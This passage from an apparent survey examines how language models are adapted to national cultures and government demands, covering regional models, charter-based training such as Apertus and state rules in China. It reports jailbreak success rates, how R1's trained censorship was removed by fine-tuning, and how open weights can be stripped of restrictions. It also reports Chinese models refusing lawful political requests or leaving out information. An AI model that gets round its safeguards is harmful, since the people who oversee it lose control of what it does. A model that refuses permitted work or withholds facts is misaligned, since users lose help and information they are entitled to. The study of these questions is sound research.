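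The best models scored only about 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95, though by a slightly different measure. Danish opinion would thus be a better guide to Dutch opinion than any of these models writing in Dutch.

A more direct test compares models built for a region with general ones. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six Indian-language models with global models, using nationally representative surveys, questions with culturally verified answers and a study with human participants. The Indian-language models matched Indian values and practices no better than the global models did, and sometimes worse. Prompting helped little. Two results described earlier are similar: the Arabic version of Llama 2 hardly agreed more with Egyptians, and the Polish, American and Chinese models showed no home advantage on World Values Survey answers.

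The Indian study's explanation is that the web text used for pretraining has a Western bias, which small or translated local datasets fail to overcome. This is plausible, but comparing finished models can't establish it, because regional models often differ from global ones in size and quality as well as in training text. According to the summary in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the same study shows that regional fine-tuning can damage the cultural knowledge a model already has.

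### Facts that are easier to reach in the local language

Language training has a better record on knowledge. A model may know a fact about Greek customs but fail to use it because its Greek is poor. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cultural knowledge from language ability for 13 languages and roughly 80 models. They asked each multiple-choice question in both English and the local language. Some were general questions whose answers don't depend on culture, and others were cultural questions from local exams and similar sources.

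First they estimated each model's ability, θ, on each kind of question in each language. In their formula, the chance of a right answer to a question of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question in English, its chance in Greek is about 60 percent when its ability is 0.39 higher and about 39 percent when its ability is 0.44 lower.

They then calculated three gaps:

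- The general gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on general questions. It reflects how well the model handles the language.
- The cultural gap is the same difference on cultural questions.
- The knowledge gap is the cultural gap minus the general gap. A positive figure means that the local language helps with cultural questions by more than the model's general skill in that language would predict.

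In the main group of general models, the general gap was negative for every model in every language, averaging −0.79, so they all handled English better. Yet the knowledge gap was positive in 98 percent of cases.

The researchers also tested five models that developers had adapted to one language. The last column compares each knowledge gap with the average for general models in that language.

| Adapted model | General gap | Cultural gap | Knowledge gap | Compared with general models |
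|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B (Greek) | −0.44 | +0.39 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B (Greek) | −0.47 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B (Polish) | −0.41 | +0.75 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind (Persian) | −0.55 | +0.14 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B (Arabic) | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

All five models were better at cultural questions in their own language than in English and had a smaller handicap on general questions than the average general model. Only the Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap than average. Zhang, Fei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning added cultural knowledge for Greek and Polish, while for Persian and Arabic it mainly improved the models' command of the language.

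The results don't establish that explanation. They compare the five models with the average of other models, so they don't show what any of the five could do before adaptation. Some of the five may have had continued pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and the results don't separate the effects of the two. All three gaps are also measured relative to English. If training on Greek made Krikri forget how to discuss Greek customs in English, its knowledge gap would rise even if it had learned nothing. AceGPT's knowledge gap wouldn't change if adaptation taught it many facts about Egypt that it could use in both Arabic and English.

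Translation may also inflate the knowledge gap for all the models. The general questions were originally written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it will lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects widen the gap. The translated cultural questions include only those whose translations native speakers rated highly, so the effect may be small.

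Another exam collection gives some evidence that translation can lower scores. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. Three of the four commercial models did better in the original language, even on subjects like mathematics and physics. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1 percent in the original languages and 75.5 percent in English. Physics questions don't require local knowledge, so the translations probably lost something, unless the models had seen the original exams in training. Most open models still did better in English, which suggests that their weakness in the local languages outweighed any damage from translation.

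In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the tested models as a group did no better than guessing on 13.6 percent of the questions about a particular region, whether asked in the original language or in translation. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Improving the models' Yoruba or Twi would help little with these questions, because the models seem not to have the facts at all. The benefit of asking in the original language also varied between countries that share a language. For Spanish, it was larger than average in Cuba and Bolivia and smaller in Panama and Uruguay.

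When training on a language begins may matter too. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that models from the United Arab Emirates had an average knowledge gap of +1.25 in Arabic, more than twice AceGPT's. Their developers had trained them on Arabic from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. The average covers only two models, but Chinese models in Chinese and French models in French also had larger gaps than foreign models.

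### What the instruction data contains

Adaptation may change so little partly because the later stages of training include very little about any culture. Sahu and colleagues measured this by having a language model label 5.6 million items from widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Use or origin | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction fine-tuning | 12.1% |
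| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions from contributors in many languages | 68.0% |
| PRISM | People's conversations with models and their preferences | 50.3% |

Subject matter explains much of the drop in cultural content after pretraining. About 42 percent of the labelled Dolci items and 89 percent of the OpenThoughts items are about mathematics, where holidays and customs rarely come up. Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from one training stage to the next, but the preference data contains more cultural content than the instruction data used before it.

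The drop is probably real but smaller than these figures imply. The labelling model read whole web pages but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page has more chances to mention something cultural. The researchers also took equal numbers of pages from most languages, so their sample is far more varied than ordinary pretraining text. A page can count as cultural just for naming a person or a dish. Human annotators often disagreed with each other and with the model about the labels.

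The Aya figure is the best argument for using instructions written by native speakers. Cultural content is more than five times as common in Aya, where people wrote their own prompts, as in the partly synthetic Dolci collection. Translating a dataset can't close that gap, because the subjects stay the same.

The CARE experiments come closest to comparing native and translated data directly. Translated preferences gave most of the benefit of native ratings in Arabic but little of it in Chinese. But the two sets of data covered different subjects. In a fair test, Egyptians would write several thousand instructions on the same subjects as a translated set, and researchers would train one model on each set and compare the models' advice with Egyptians' own.

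Sahu and colleagues also tried filtering an instruction dataset for cultural content. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages and kept the 474,800 examples that were cultural. That is too many to count as a small dataset, but most are translations of each other. If each remaining prompt appears in every language, there are only about 7,000 different prompts. They then fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual assistant with 3.35 billion weights.

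Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on the NormAd stories about social norms. It fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural facts, and by 5.0 points on mathematics problems in several languages. The loss in mathematics may have little to do with culture, since any further training on this translated data might have caused it. The main experiment had no comparison with an equal number of random examples, so it cannot rule this out.

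They instead kept all the data and labeled it. They added markers to the end of each prompt and the start of each answer, giving the type of cultural content, place, subject, task and language. They removed the markers from the prompt in half of the examples and dropped about half of the markers at random in the rest, so the model had to learn to work without a full set. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya on the same data with and without markers.

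| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Global after cultural fine-tuning | Base version, no markers | Base version, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Everyday cultural facts (BLEnD) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| General exam questions | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |

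An eight-point rise on social norms with no loss in mathematics is a much better result. The markers may help the model use what it has already learned about a place when a question requires it. But the researchers added all the markers at once, so some of the gain could come from the markers for subject or task. The model's knowledge of everyday facts also fell slightly, and it still avoided stereotypes far less often than Tiny Aya Global. None of the five tests measures how a model would weigh a son's duty against his career.

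### National models against general ones

A sovereign model is one that domestic institutions build or adapt and present as a national alternative to foreign models. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models alongside GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The test had between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language, drawn from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each model's home language, or in Norwegian for the Swedish-built Nordic-Llama3.

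| Model and developer's country | Sovereign model | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Exaone3-7.8B (South Korea) | 44.8 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden) | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

Only the Chinese models beat GPT-4o on their own country's questions. On Korean questions, HyperClovaX scored 16 points below GPT-4o but 14 to 16 points above the large French and Chinese models, which suggests that training on a lot of Korean text helped.

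The last two rows matter more for small-scale adaptation, because Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 both began as Llama 3 8B. Neither did better than Meta's own version, even though the Thai questions came from an exam collection by Typhoon's developer.

Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' answers to open questions about local customs from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai, against 1.0 for Llama 3, and 3.0 for fit with Thai norms, against Llama's 3.5. This is what one would expect if language training improved the model's Thai and changed nothing else, but with so few raters per language, a half-point difference means very little. Nordic-Llama3 scored below Llama on both counts in Norwegian. HyperClovaX did better, fitting Korean norms slightly less well than GPT-4o on the questions (4.3 against 4.8) and slightly better when the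 models continued a passage from a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3).

The adaptation did unintentionally make the models easier to jailbreak. Chae and colleagues sent each model 750 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers that a model would normally refuse to give. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 15.6 percent of them, and the adapted models, Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, did so two to three times as often. Language training can therefore weaken a model's existing restraints without bringing its values any closer to Thai or Nordic ones.

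These models date from around 2024, and the exams mainly test knowledge of history, geography and institutions, which a person can learn without sharing the citizens' views. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer comparison that is closer to ordinary advice. For each of ten countries, native speakers helped select 100 requests that contain a hidden local sensitivity. In a Turkish example, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many Turks consider disrespectful. GPT-5.2 checked whether each relevant reply mentioned the problem.

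Among ten leading general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the most problems, 76.1 percent on average. Most of the 27 local models flagged fewer than 15 percent of the problems in their own country, and several flagged none. Many local models are small, but size doesn't fully explain the low scores, since some large models also did badly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 11.5 percent, and Mistral Large 3, from a French company, flagged only 11 percent of the French problems. The score is also biased because it counts only explicit mentions. A model that suggested giving the bread to the birds without mentioning the problem might get no credit, though a Turkish user might prefer that suggestion to a lecture.

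The leading models often failed to bring up a custom that they recognised in a more direct request. Choi and colleagues found that the models recognised 83.2 percent of sensitivities in short, direct requests, and 49.9 percent when the same sensitivities were details in longer requests. The Egyptian son's question is one of these longer requests. He will ask about nurses, costs and his working hours, and may never mention what his uncles think of care homes.

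## Localization directed by governments

Suppose the Egyptian government commissioned the chatbot that the son consults about his mother. It could ask the developer for good Arabic or for answers that comply with Egyptian law. It could ask for a model that refuses to discuss certain subjects, such as protests over pensions, or one that defends the government's record on care for the elderly. It could also ask for advice that reflects the range of opinion among Egyptians. Only this last request is for cultural value alignment, though a minister might call any of them "our values".

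Developers have three main ways to meet a government's localization requests. They can fine-tune the model, write a system prompt (a standing instruction that the software puts before every conversation), or add a filter (a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them).

| Request | System prompt | Filter | Fine-tuning on a small dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language | Selects the language but can't make a weak model fluent | No help | Improves fluency, though large gains usually take more text |
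| Legal compliance | States the rules and is easy to update | Blocks banned content and can tell the user why | Makes compliance a habit, but needs repeating when the law changes |
| Refusals | Works until a user talks the model out of it | Works on subjects that are easy to detect | Works well, but outsiders can undo it if the weights are public |
| A political line | Can dictate one | Can only remove opposing answers | Can make the line the model's default |
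| The population's values | Modest, uneven gains | No help | Small gains, often with a loss of variety |

Small datasets are better suited to teaching a model a political line than a population's values. A political line has one approved answer to each question, and small datasets have had their largest effects when the training was one-sided, as with Bhatia and colleagues' pairs of replies on immigration. Population values are harder to teach because people in a population disagree with each other, and training tends to lose that disagreement.

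Users can also detect a filter more easily than a political line trained into the weights, because a filter can display a notice that it has removed something, while the trained line looks like the model's ordinary opinion.

### OpenAI's rules for national versions

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025), which offers governments a ChatGPT customized for their citizens' language and culture, as well as help with data centres. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February 2026, sets limits on this customization. Localization may change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it adds. In all deployments, OpenAI prohibits persecution,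 mass surveillance and uses that erode civic participation.

These are fairly strict rules about facts, but they leave value judgments unclear. OpenAI wants localized systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", yet it names only language and tone as open to change. Two versions of ChatGPT could give the Egyptian son the same balance of facts about nursing costs, but one could advise him to take his mother in and the other could advise a care home. The policy doesn't settle whether a government could ask for one of those versions.

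The promises about facts and disclosure cover only services that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. They might not cover a version that a ministry runs for its own staff, although the ban on persecution and mass surveillance would still apply.

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a ChatGPT tuned for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told the news site Semafor that the version was for the government's use. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would stay available in the country, with restrictions on content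 that Emirati law prohibits.

According to Albergotti, OpenAI planned to use post-training to adapt its model for the UAE, because retraining from scratch would cost too much. His example is small adjustments that help a model make better use of the local dialect in its pretraining text. Those adjustments change the model's language, but making it follow a political line would require different training data, and OpenAI has not published any such data for the UAE.

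It is unclear whether the project still exists in this form. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes agreements from November 2026, none of which is for a UAE-tuned chatbot. The most detailed agreement is for a system that translates regulations into machine-readable form so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permits and certificates, with a first pilot on food imports. Every assessment must be traceable to a rule, and officials make the final decision. This is a narrow, checkable kind of legal compliance that requires no view about the monarchy. There is no public sign that the specialized ChatGPT has launched, and no evaluation of its political answers.

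Estonia's version is further along and much less political. OpenAI (2025) agreed with the government to provide ChatGPT Edu to secondary schools, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades. OpenAI now describes the deployment as nationwide. The localized pilot for students adds the Estonian curriculum and local teaching methods. Estonian scientists helped develop it, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, and the aim is to make pupils work things out for themselves instead of copying answers.

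The Estonian project seems to rely on prompting. OpenAI's newsletter *The Future Starts in This Room* describes the school version as having "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture". If that is the whole method, the project involves no value fine-tuning. OpenAI and Estonia do not appear to have published the prompts, or any test of how they change the model's answers on subjects where Estonians differ from Americans. Making a tutor ask pupils to try again before it gives the answer changes its teaching style, which is a much smaller change than giving it a different view of family or religion.

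### China's rules and the models' answers

China has gone furthest in writing values into law. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including harmony, equality and patriotism, which few people anywhere would reject. The article's prohibitions are more specific and cover content that incites the subversion of state power or harms national unity, along with discrimination, violence and obscenity.

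A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns the law into tests. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The second set must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, culture and history. Developers write their own questions and generally keep them private, so outsiders can't check what counts as a good answer.

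The 5 percent limit probably has a large effect on what the models learn, because it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything about Chinese politics. The model needs acceptable things to say about the political system. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models giving answers that repeat state-aligned narratives, change the subject or leave information out, which a count of refusals would miss. It also describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that refused to answer when asked what young Chinese people think of the Chinese political system. That question is about the population's values, and the restriction prevented the model from reporting them.

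*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines which political requests models refuse. The researchers varied each request's political position and its potential to help people organize. Chinese-developed models refused 42 percent of anti-government requests that had little of this potential. They refused requests with high potential much more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government.

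The researchers asked the same models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of answering them. Three models completed the task without refusing, and they correctly classified 95.2 percent of the mild political criticism as not mobilizing. The models refused many complaints even though they could distinguish them from calls to assemble, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the refusals.

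The results fit a state's worries about organized groups better than they fit ordinary Chinese opinion, since the public has no obvious reason to object to a peaceful pro-government rally. They can't show which rule or training example caused a refusal, because the developers don't publish that data. Nor do they show any effect on everyday values, since a model can refuse to discuss a protest and still give a Chinese man the same advice about his mother as an American model would.

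### R1 1776: removing restrictions with a modest dataset

The best-documented use of a small dataset in this area was to undo government-directed localization. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), R1's restrictions came from training as well as from filters around the chatbot, so a user who downloads the weights avoids the filters but keeps the trained restrictions. The paper rejects both the idea that the censorship is a superficial layer over a neutral model and the idea that it is a permanent part of R1.

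Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1 further and released the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. The company reported that human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and that it then collected about 40,000 prompts on those topics in several languages, with factual answers. This is at the upper end of what counts as a small dataset, but tiny compared with R1's original training data.

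*R1dacted* (2025) independently tested Perplexity's model on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. None of the replies showed the censorship patterns the researchers had identified. Their own jailbreak of the original R1, which involved no training, left such patterns in 2.14 percent of the replies.

R1 1776 did not refuse to answer, but two OpenAI models rated the factual accuracy of its replies at only 41.8 and 37.5 percent. Because the judges were AI models, the true accuracy may be higher or lower. Still, the figures suggest that 40,000 examples were enough to make the model answer but not enough to make its answers reliable. Some of the missing facts may never have been in R1's pretraining text, or later training may have distorted R1's version of them.

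The same gap could affect a government that wants to add restrictions to a model. A model can probably learn quickly from a small dataset to refuse a few hundred topics, since refusing needs no knowledge. Learning to defend a policy convincingly takes more. If the developer releases the weights, other people can remove the restrictions at similar cost, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* mentions a group that did so by editing or compressing the weights. Albergotti expects this to make AI harder for governments to control than social media, because opposition groups could share modified models small enough to run on a phone.

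### Apertus and its written charter

Switzerland's Apertus is the most useful case for studying how a written charter shapes a model's behaviour, because its developers published the charter, the data and the code. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and no ministry dictated its values. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) attributes the decision to build it to a new public supercomputer, a wish for national control, and a commitment to respect data rights and public values.

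*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a charter of eleven articles, just over two pages long. It draws on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that replies avoid making users dependent on the AI. Other articles cover clear writing, preventing harm, collective decisions and long-term consequences.

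The charter entered the model's training in five steps:

1. The developers added 226 questions and answers based on the charter to the supervised fine-tuning data. The whole set had about four million examples, so fewer than one in 16,000 was about the charter.
2. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, sorted a large collection of prompts by whether the answer depends on a person's ideology. With some additions from other collections, this gave 72,698 controversial prompts.
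3. Five models from the Llama and Qwen families answered these prompts while playing various characters, one of which was based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own to each.
4. Qwen3-32B read the full charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the principles. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
5. Preference training made the best-rated answers more likely.

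The rating uses the judge's uncertainty as well as its first choice. If Qwen gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 7 and 40 percent to a score of 8, the answer gets 7.4. Training then depends on how an answer ranks against Apertus's own ten. Let R be the share of those ten answers that score no higher. The loss for one answer is

loss = ( R − b × log Z − b × log( p / p₀ ) )², with Z = b × ( e^(1/b) − 1 )

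As in the formula for CARE, p and p₀ are the answer's probabilities now and before this stage of training. The number b controls how far the model may move, and it averaged about 0.03. The loss is zero when p / p₀ equals e^(R/b) / Z. At that average, an answer that matches or beats all ten should become about 33 times as likely. One that matches or beats nine should become 1.2 times as likely, and one that matches or beats only eight should fall to about 1/24 of its earlier probability. A short training run won't reach these targets, but they depend heavily on which answer the judge ranks first.

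Qwen, a Chinese company's model, classified which prompts were controversial and determined what Swiss principles required in each case. There is no evidence that this slanted the results, but Qwen models have political restrictions, and a charter about neutrality leaves much open to interpretation. For example, the charter's article on autonomy favours advising a user to respect her own limits over advising her to put her family first, but how strongly it does so depended on Qwen's interpretation.

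Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers worse over several rounds and checking whether the scores fell. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge notices declining quality, but it provides little evidence about whether a Swiss reader would rank two good but opposed answers in the same order as the judge.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, of whom about 88 percent passed an attention check. Excluding neutral responses, average agreement with the articles was 97.3 percent, and the lowest was 92.6 percent, for the article against giving licensed professional advice. They say this gives them confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

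Respondents did agree with the principles, but their agreement doesn't seem distinctively Swiss. Most people in most countries would want a chatbot to be accurate, polite and harmless, and the researchers did not survey anyone outside Switzerland. Respondents ranked the articles on knowledge and sound reasoning first, and considered the article on collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven, less important. The survey also measured approval of the principles, not of the trained model's answers.

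Swiss referendums would allow a much harder test of Apertus's charter training. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine language models the official booklets for 48 federal votes held between 2021 and 2026, then compared their votes with the real results. The models looked progressive on abstract political questions and more centrist on actual proposals. This method compares a model's votes with those of a population that read the same arguments. Running it on Apertus before and after the charter training would show whether the training brought the model closer to Swiss voters, though only on subjects that reach the ballot.

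CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, and Public AI claims in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that the new version follows the charter more closely. At release, the developers had not yet published the benchmark results, which the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, said would appear in a later technical report. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counted more than four million downloads of Apertus in its first year but noted weaknesses on key tasks that limit its ability to compete.

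### South Korea's test of origin

South Korea plans to launch a free public AI service on 15 December 2026. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, developed it and were carrying out final reviews in early December, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The service will combine general chatbots with agents that connect to government systems.

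South Korea's stated reasons for launching a public AI chatbot are mostly about dependence, cost and data. In The Straits Times' *South Korea to launch free home-grown AI chatbot in 2026*, officials say they want to rely less on foreign platforms and to give people who don't pay for subscriptions access to good AI. According to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, President Lee Jae Myung spoke at a meeting about protecting national data, and the science minister said there that the technology would be almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services. None of these aims requires the model to share Koreans' views on family or religion.

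The Korean science ministry does not accept a fine-tuned foreign model as sovereign, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz (2026). It wants Korean developers to design the architecture and do the pretraining, though it may allow an open-source base with no licensing dependence. At least half of the service must run on a domestic sovereign model and another 30 percent on other Korean companies' models. Foreign models may fill only unavoidable gaps, without state subsidy.

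This rule is about control of supply, since a foreign company can't raise the price of a model that Koreans built, or withdraw it. It is an unreliable test of values. A foreign model fine-tuned on Koreans' own judgments would fail even if its advice matched theirs, while a model pretrained in Seoul could pass even if its developers had trained it to answer questions using replies written by American and Chinese models. The use of Llama and Qwen in training Apertus shows how easily that can happen. Earlier audits of sovereign models also found that domestic origin often brought no advantage in cultural knowledge.

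The service could eventually produce better data about Korean values than any existing dataset. TechRadar's *Other governments will be watching this closely* (2026) notes that the ministry expects the companies to find ways to make money, possibly from users' prompts. Millions of conversations would show what Koreans ask about and which replies they find useful. But people choose replies mainly for helpfulness, so the logs would be only indirect evidence of values. They would also contain details about illness, debt and family conflict that people might not want the state's contractors to reuse. Neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have published a values dataset or an evaluation of the service's value judgments.

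South Korea is unsure how far to pursue domestic models. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that the national model project, which originally aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of leading models, will choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) programme for frontier models is due to start the following month.

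### May a government define its people's values?

The argument for letting governments decide starts from the fact that a model will have somebody's values anyway. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for a Danish model. If Denmark doesn't write down the principles its model should follow, the model will inherit those of the leading companies, which design their systems for use everywhere, without any particular country's laws or democratic traditions in mind. Danish voters can remove a government but not those companies' managers. They can also read a public charter and argue about it, which they can't do with preference data because its values are implicit in thousands of choices between replies.

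Elected governments also have a say in what public institutions tell people. They approve school curricula and decide what advice a benefits office gives. A state that pays for a chatbot to help citizens claim benefits can reasonably require the chatbot to apply the country's own law.

But this authority is much stronger for law than for personal values. A parliament can decide whether children must pay for a parent's care, and a chatbot should report that decision accurately. That law doesn't settle how much a son should sacrifice for his mother, and citizens never asked parliament to decide that. The democratic argument also doesn't apply to a government that its people can't vote out or safely criticize. In the UAE, the reported hope was for a line consistent with the monarchy's, which doesn't show how many Emiratis agree with it.

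People in such countries still deserve advice that fits their lives, and a model with Californian default values serves them badly. Surveys and interviews, even with the faults described earlier, are better evidence of what they want than a government's approval, because researchers can check the model's answers against them and find out when the answers are wrong.

Minorities have a complaint against democratic governments too. Majority rule in elections doesn't require every citizen to receive the majority's advice in private. An Egyptian widow who would prefer a good care home to her son's spare room gains nothing from a model that has learned what most Egyptians think a son should do. Training often loses minority views unintentionally. A state that chooses the values can also exclude those views deliberately, and it can restrict the means by which a minority might persuade others. For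 example, a model that won't help people organize a lawful meeting makes majority opinion harder to change.

Supporters of self-determination can correctly reply that a foreign model also leaves out local minorities. But that is an argument for recording disagreement, which neither a foreign company nor a ministry has much reason to do by default.

Beltoft and colleagues propose marking each provision of a national AI charter as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious opposition, or rests on human rights. For a contested provision, the charter would include the main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, along with which group supports each and why. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until somebody uses the model in a specific setting, for instance when two countries' laws conflict.

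A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a recognizable group. An Egyptian charter might then state as its main version that families should care for ageing parents at home, and as a minority version that a parent's independence comes first. A model could present both views to a son asking about his parents' care, or use the main version unless he asked for the other. The same body would draft both versions so that weaker writing would not put the minority position at a disadvantage. If one group's position stayed in the minority through every revision, outsiders could see that and ask whether somebody had captured the process.

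The condition about groups could exclude the people who most need protection. A dissident whose view has no organized following, or whose group is illegal, might never meet it. Somebody also has to choose the body that decides, and no legitimate authority exists yet to design the process that would create one. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also arises when states are founded.

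The proposal was tested in a computer simulation in which citizens suggest changes to the charter and a committee accepts or rejects them. The charter remained stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75 percent of the committee acted in good faith. This is mildly reassuring about trolls and organized campaigns in a country like Denmark. The result doesn't cover a government that appoints the committee to protect itself, because most of the simulated committee is honest by assumption.

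Apertus falls short of this model of participation because its developers wrote the charter and then asked residents whether they agreed, without giving them power to change it. The developers plan to open the charter to other institutions and communities. Even so, a Swiss citizen who dislikes Article 8 can already read it, see how the developers used it in training and retrain the model without it. An Emirati official using a specially tuned ChatGPT could not tell whether an answer reflected his country's culture or its government's preferences unless OpenAI or G42 published the instructions and training examples.
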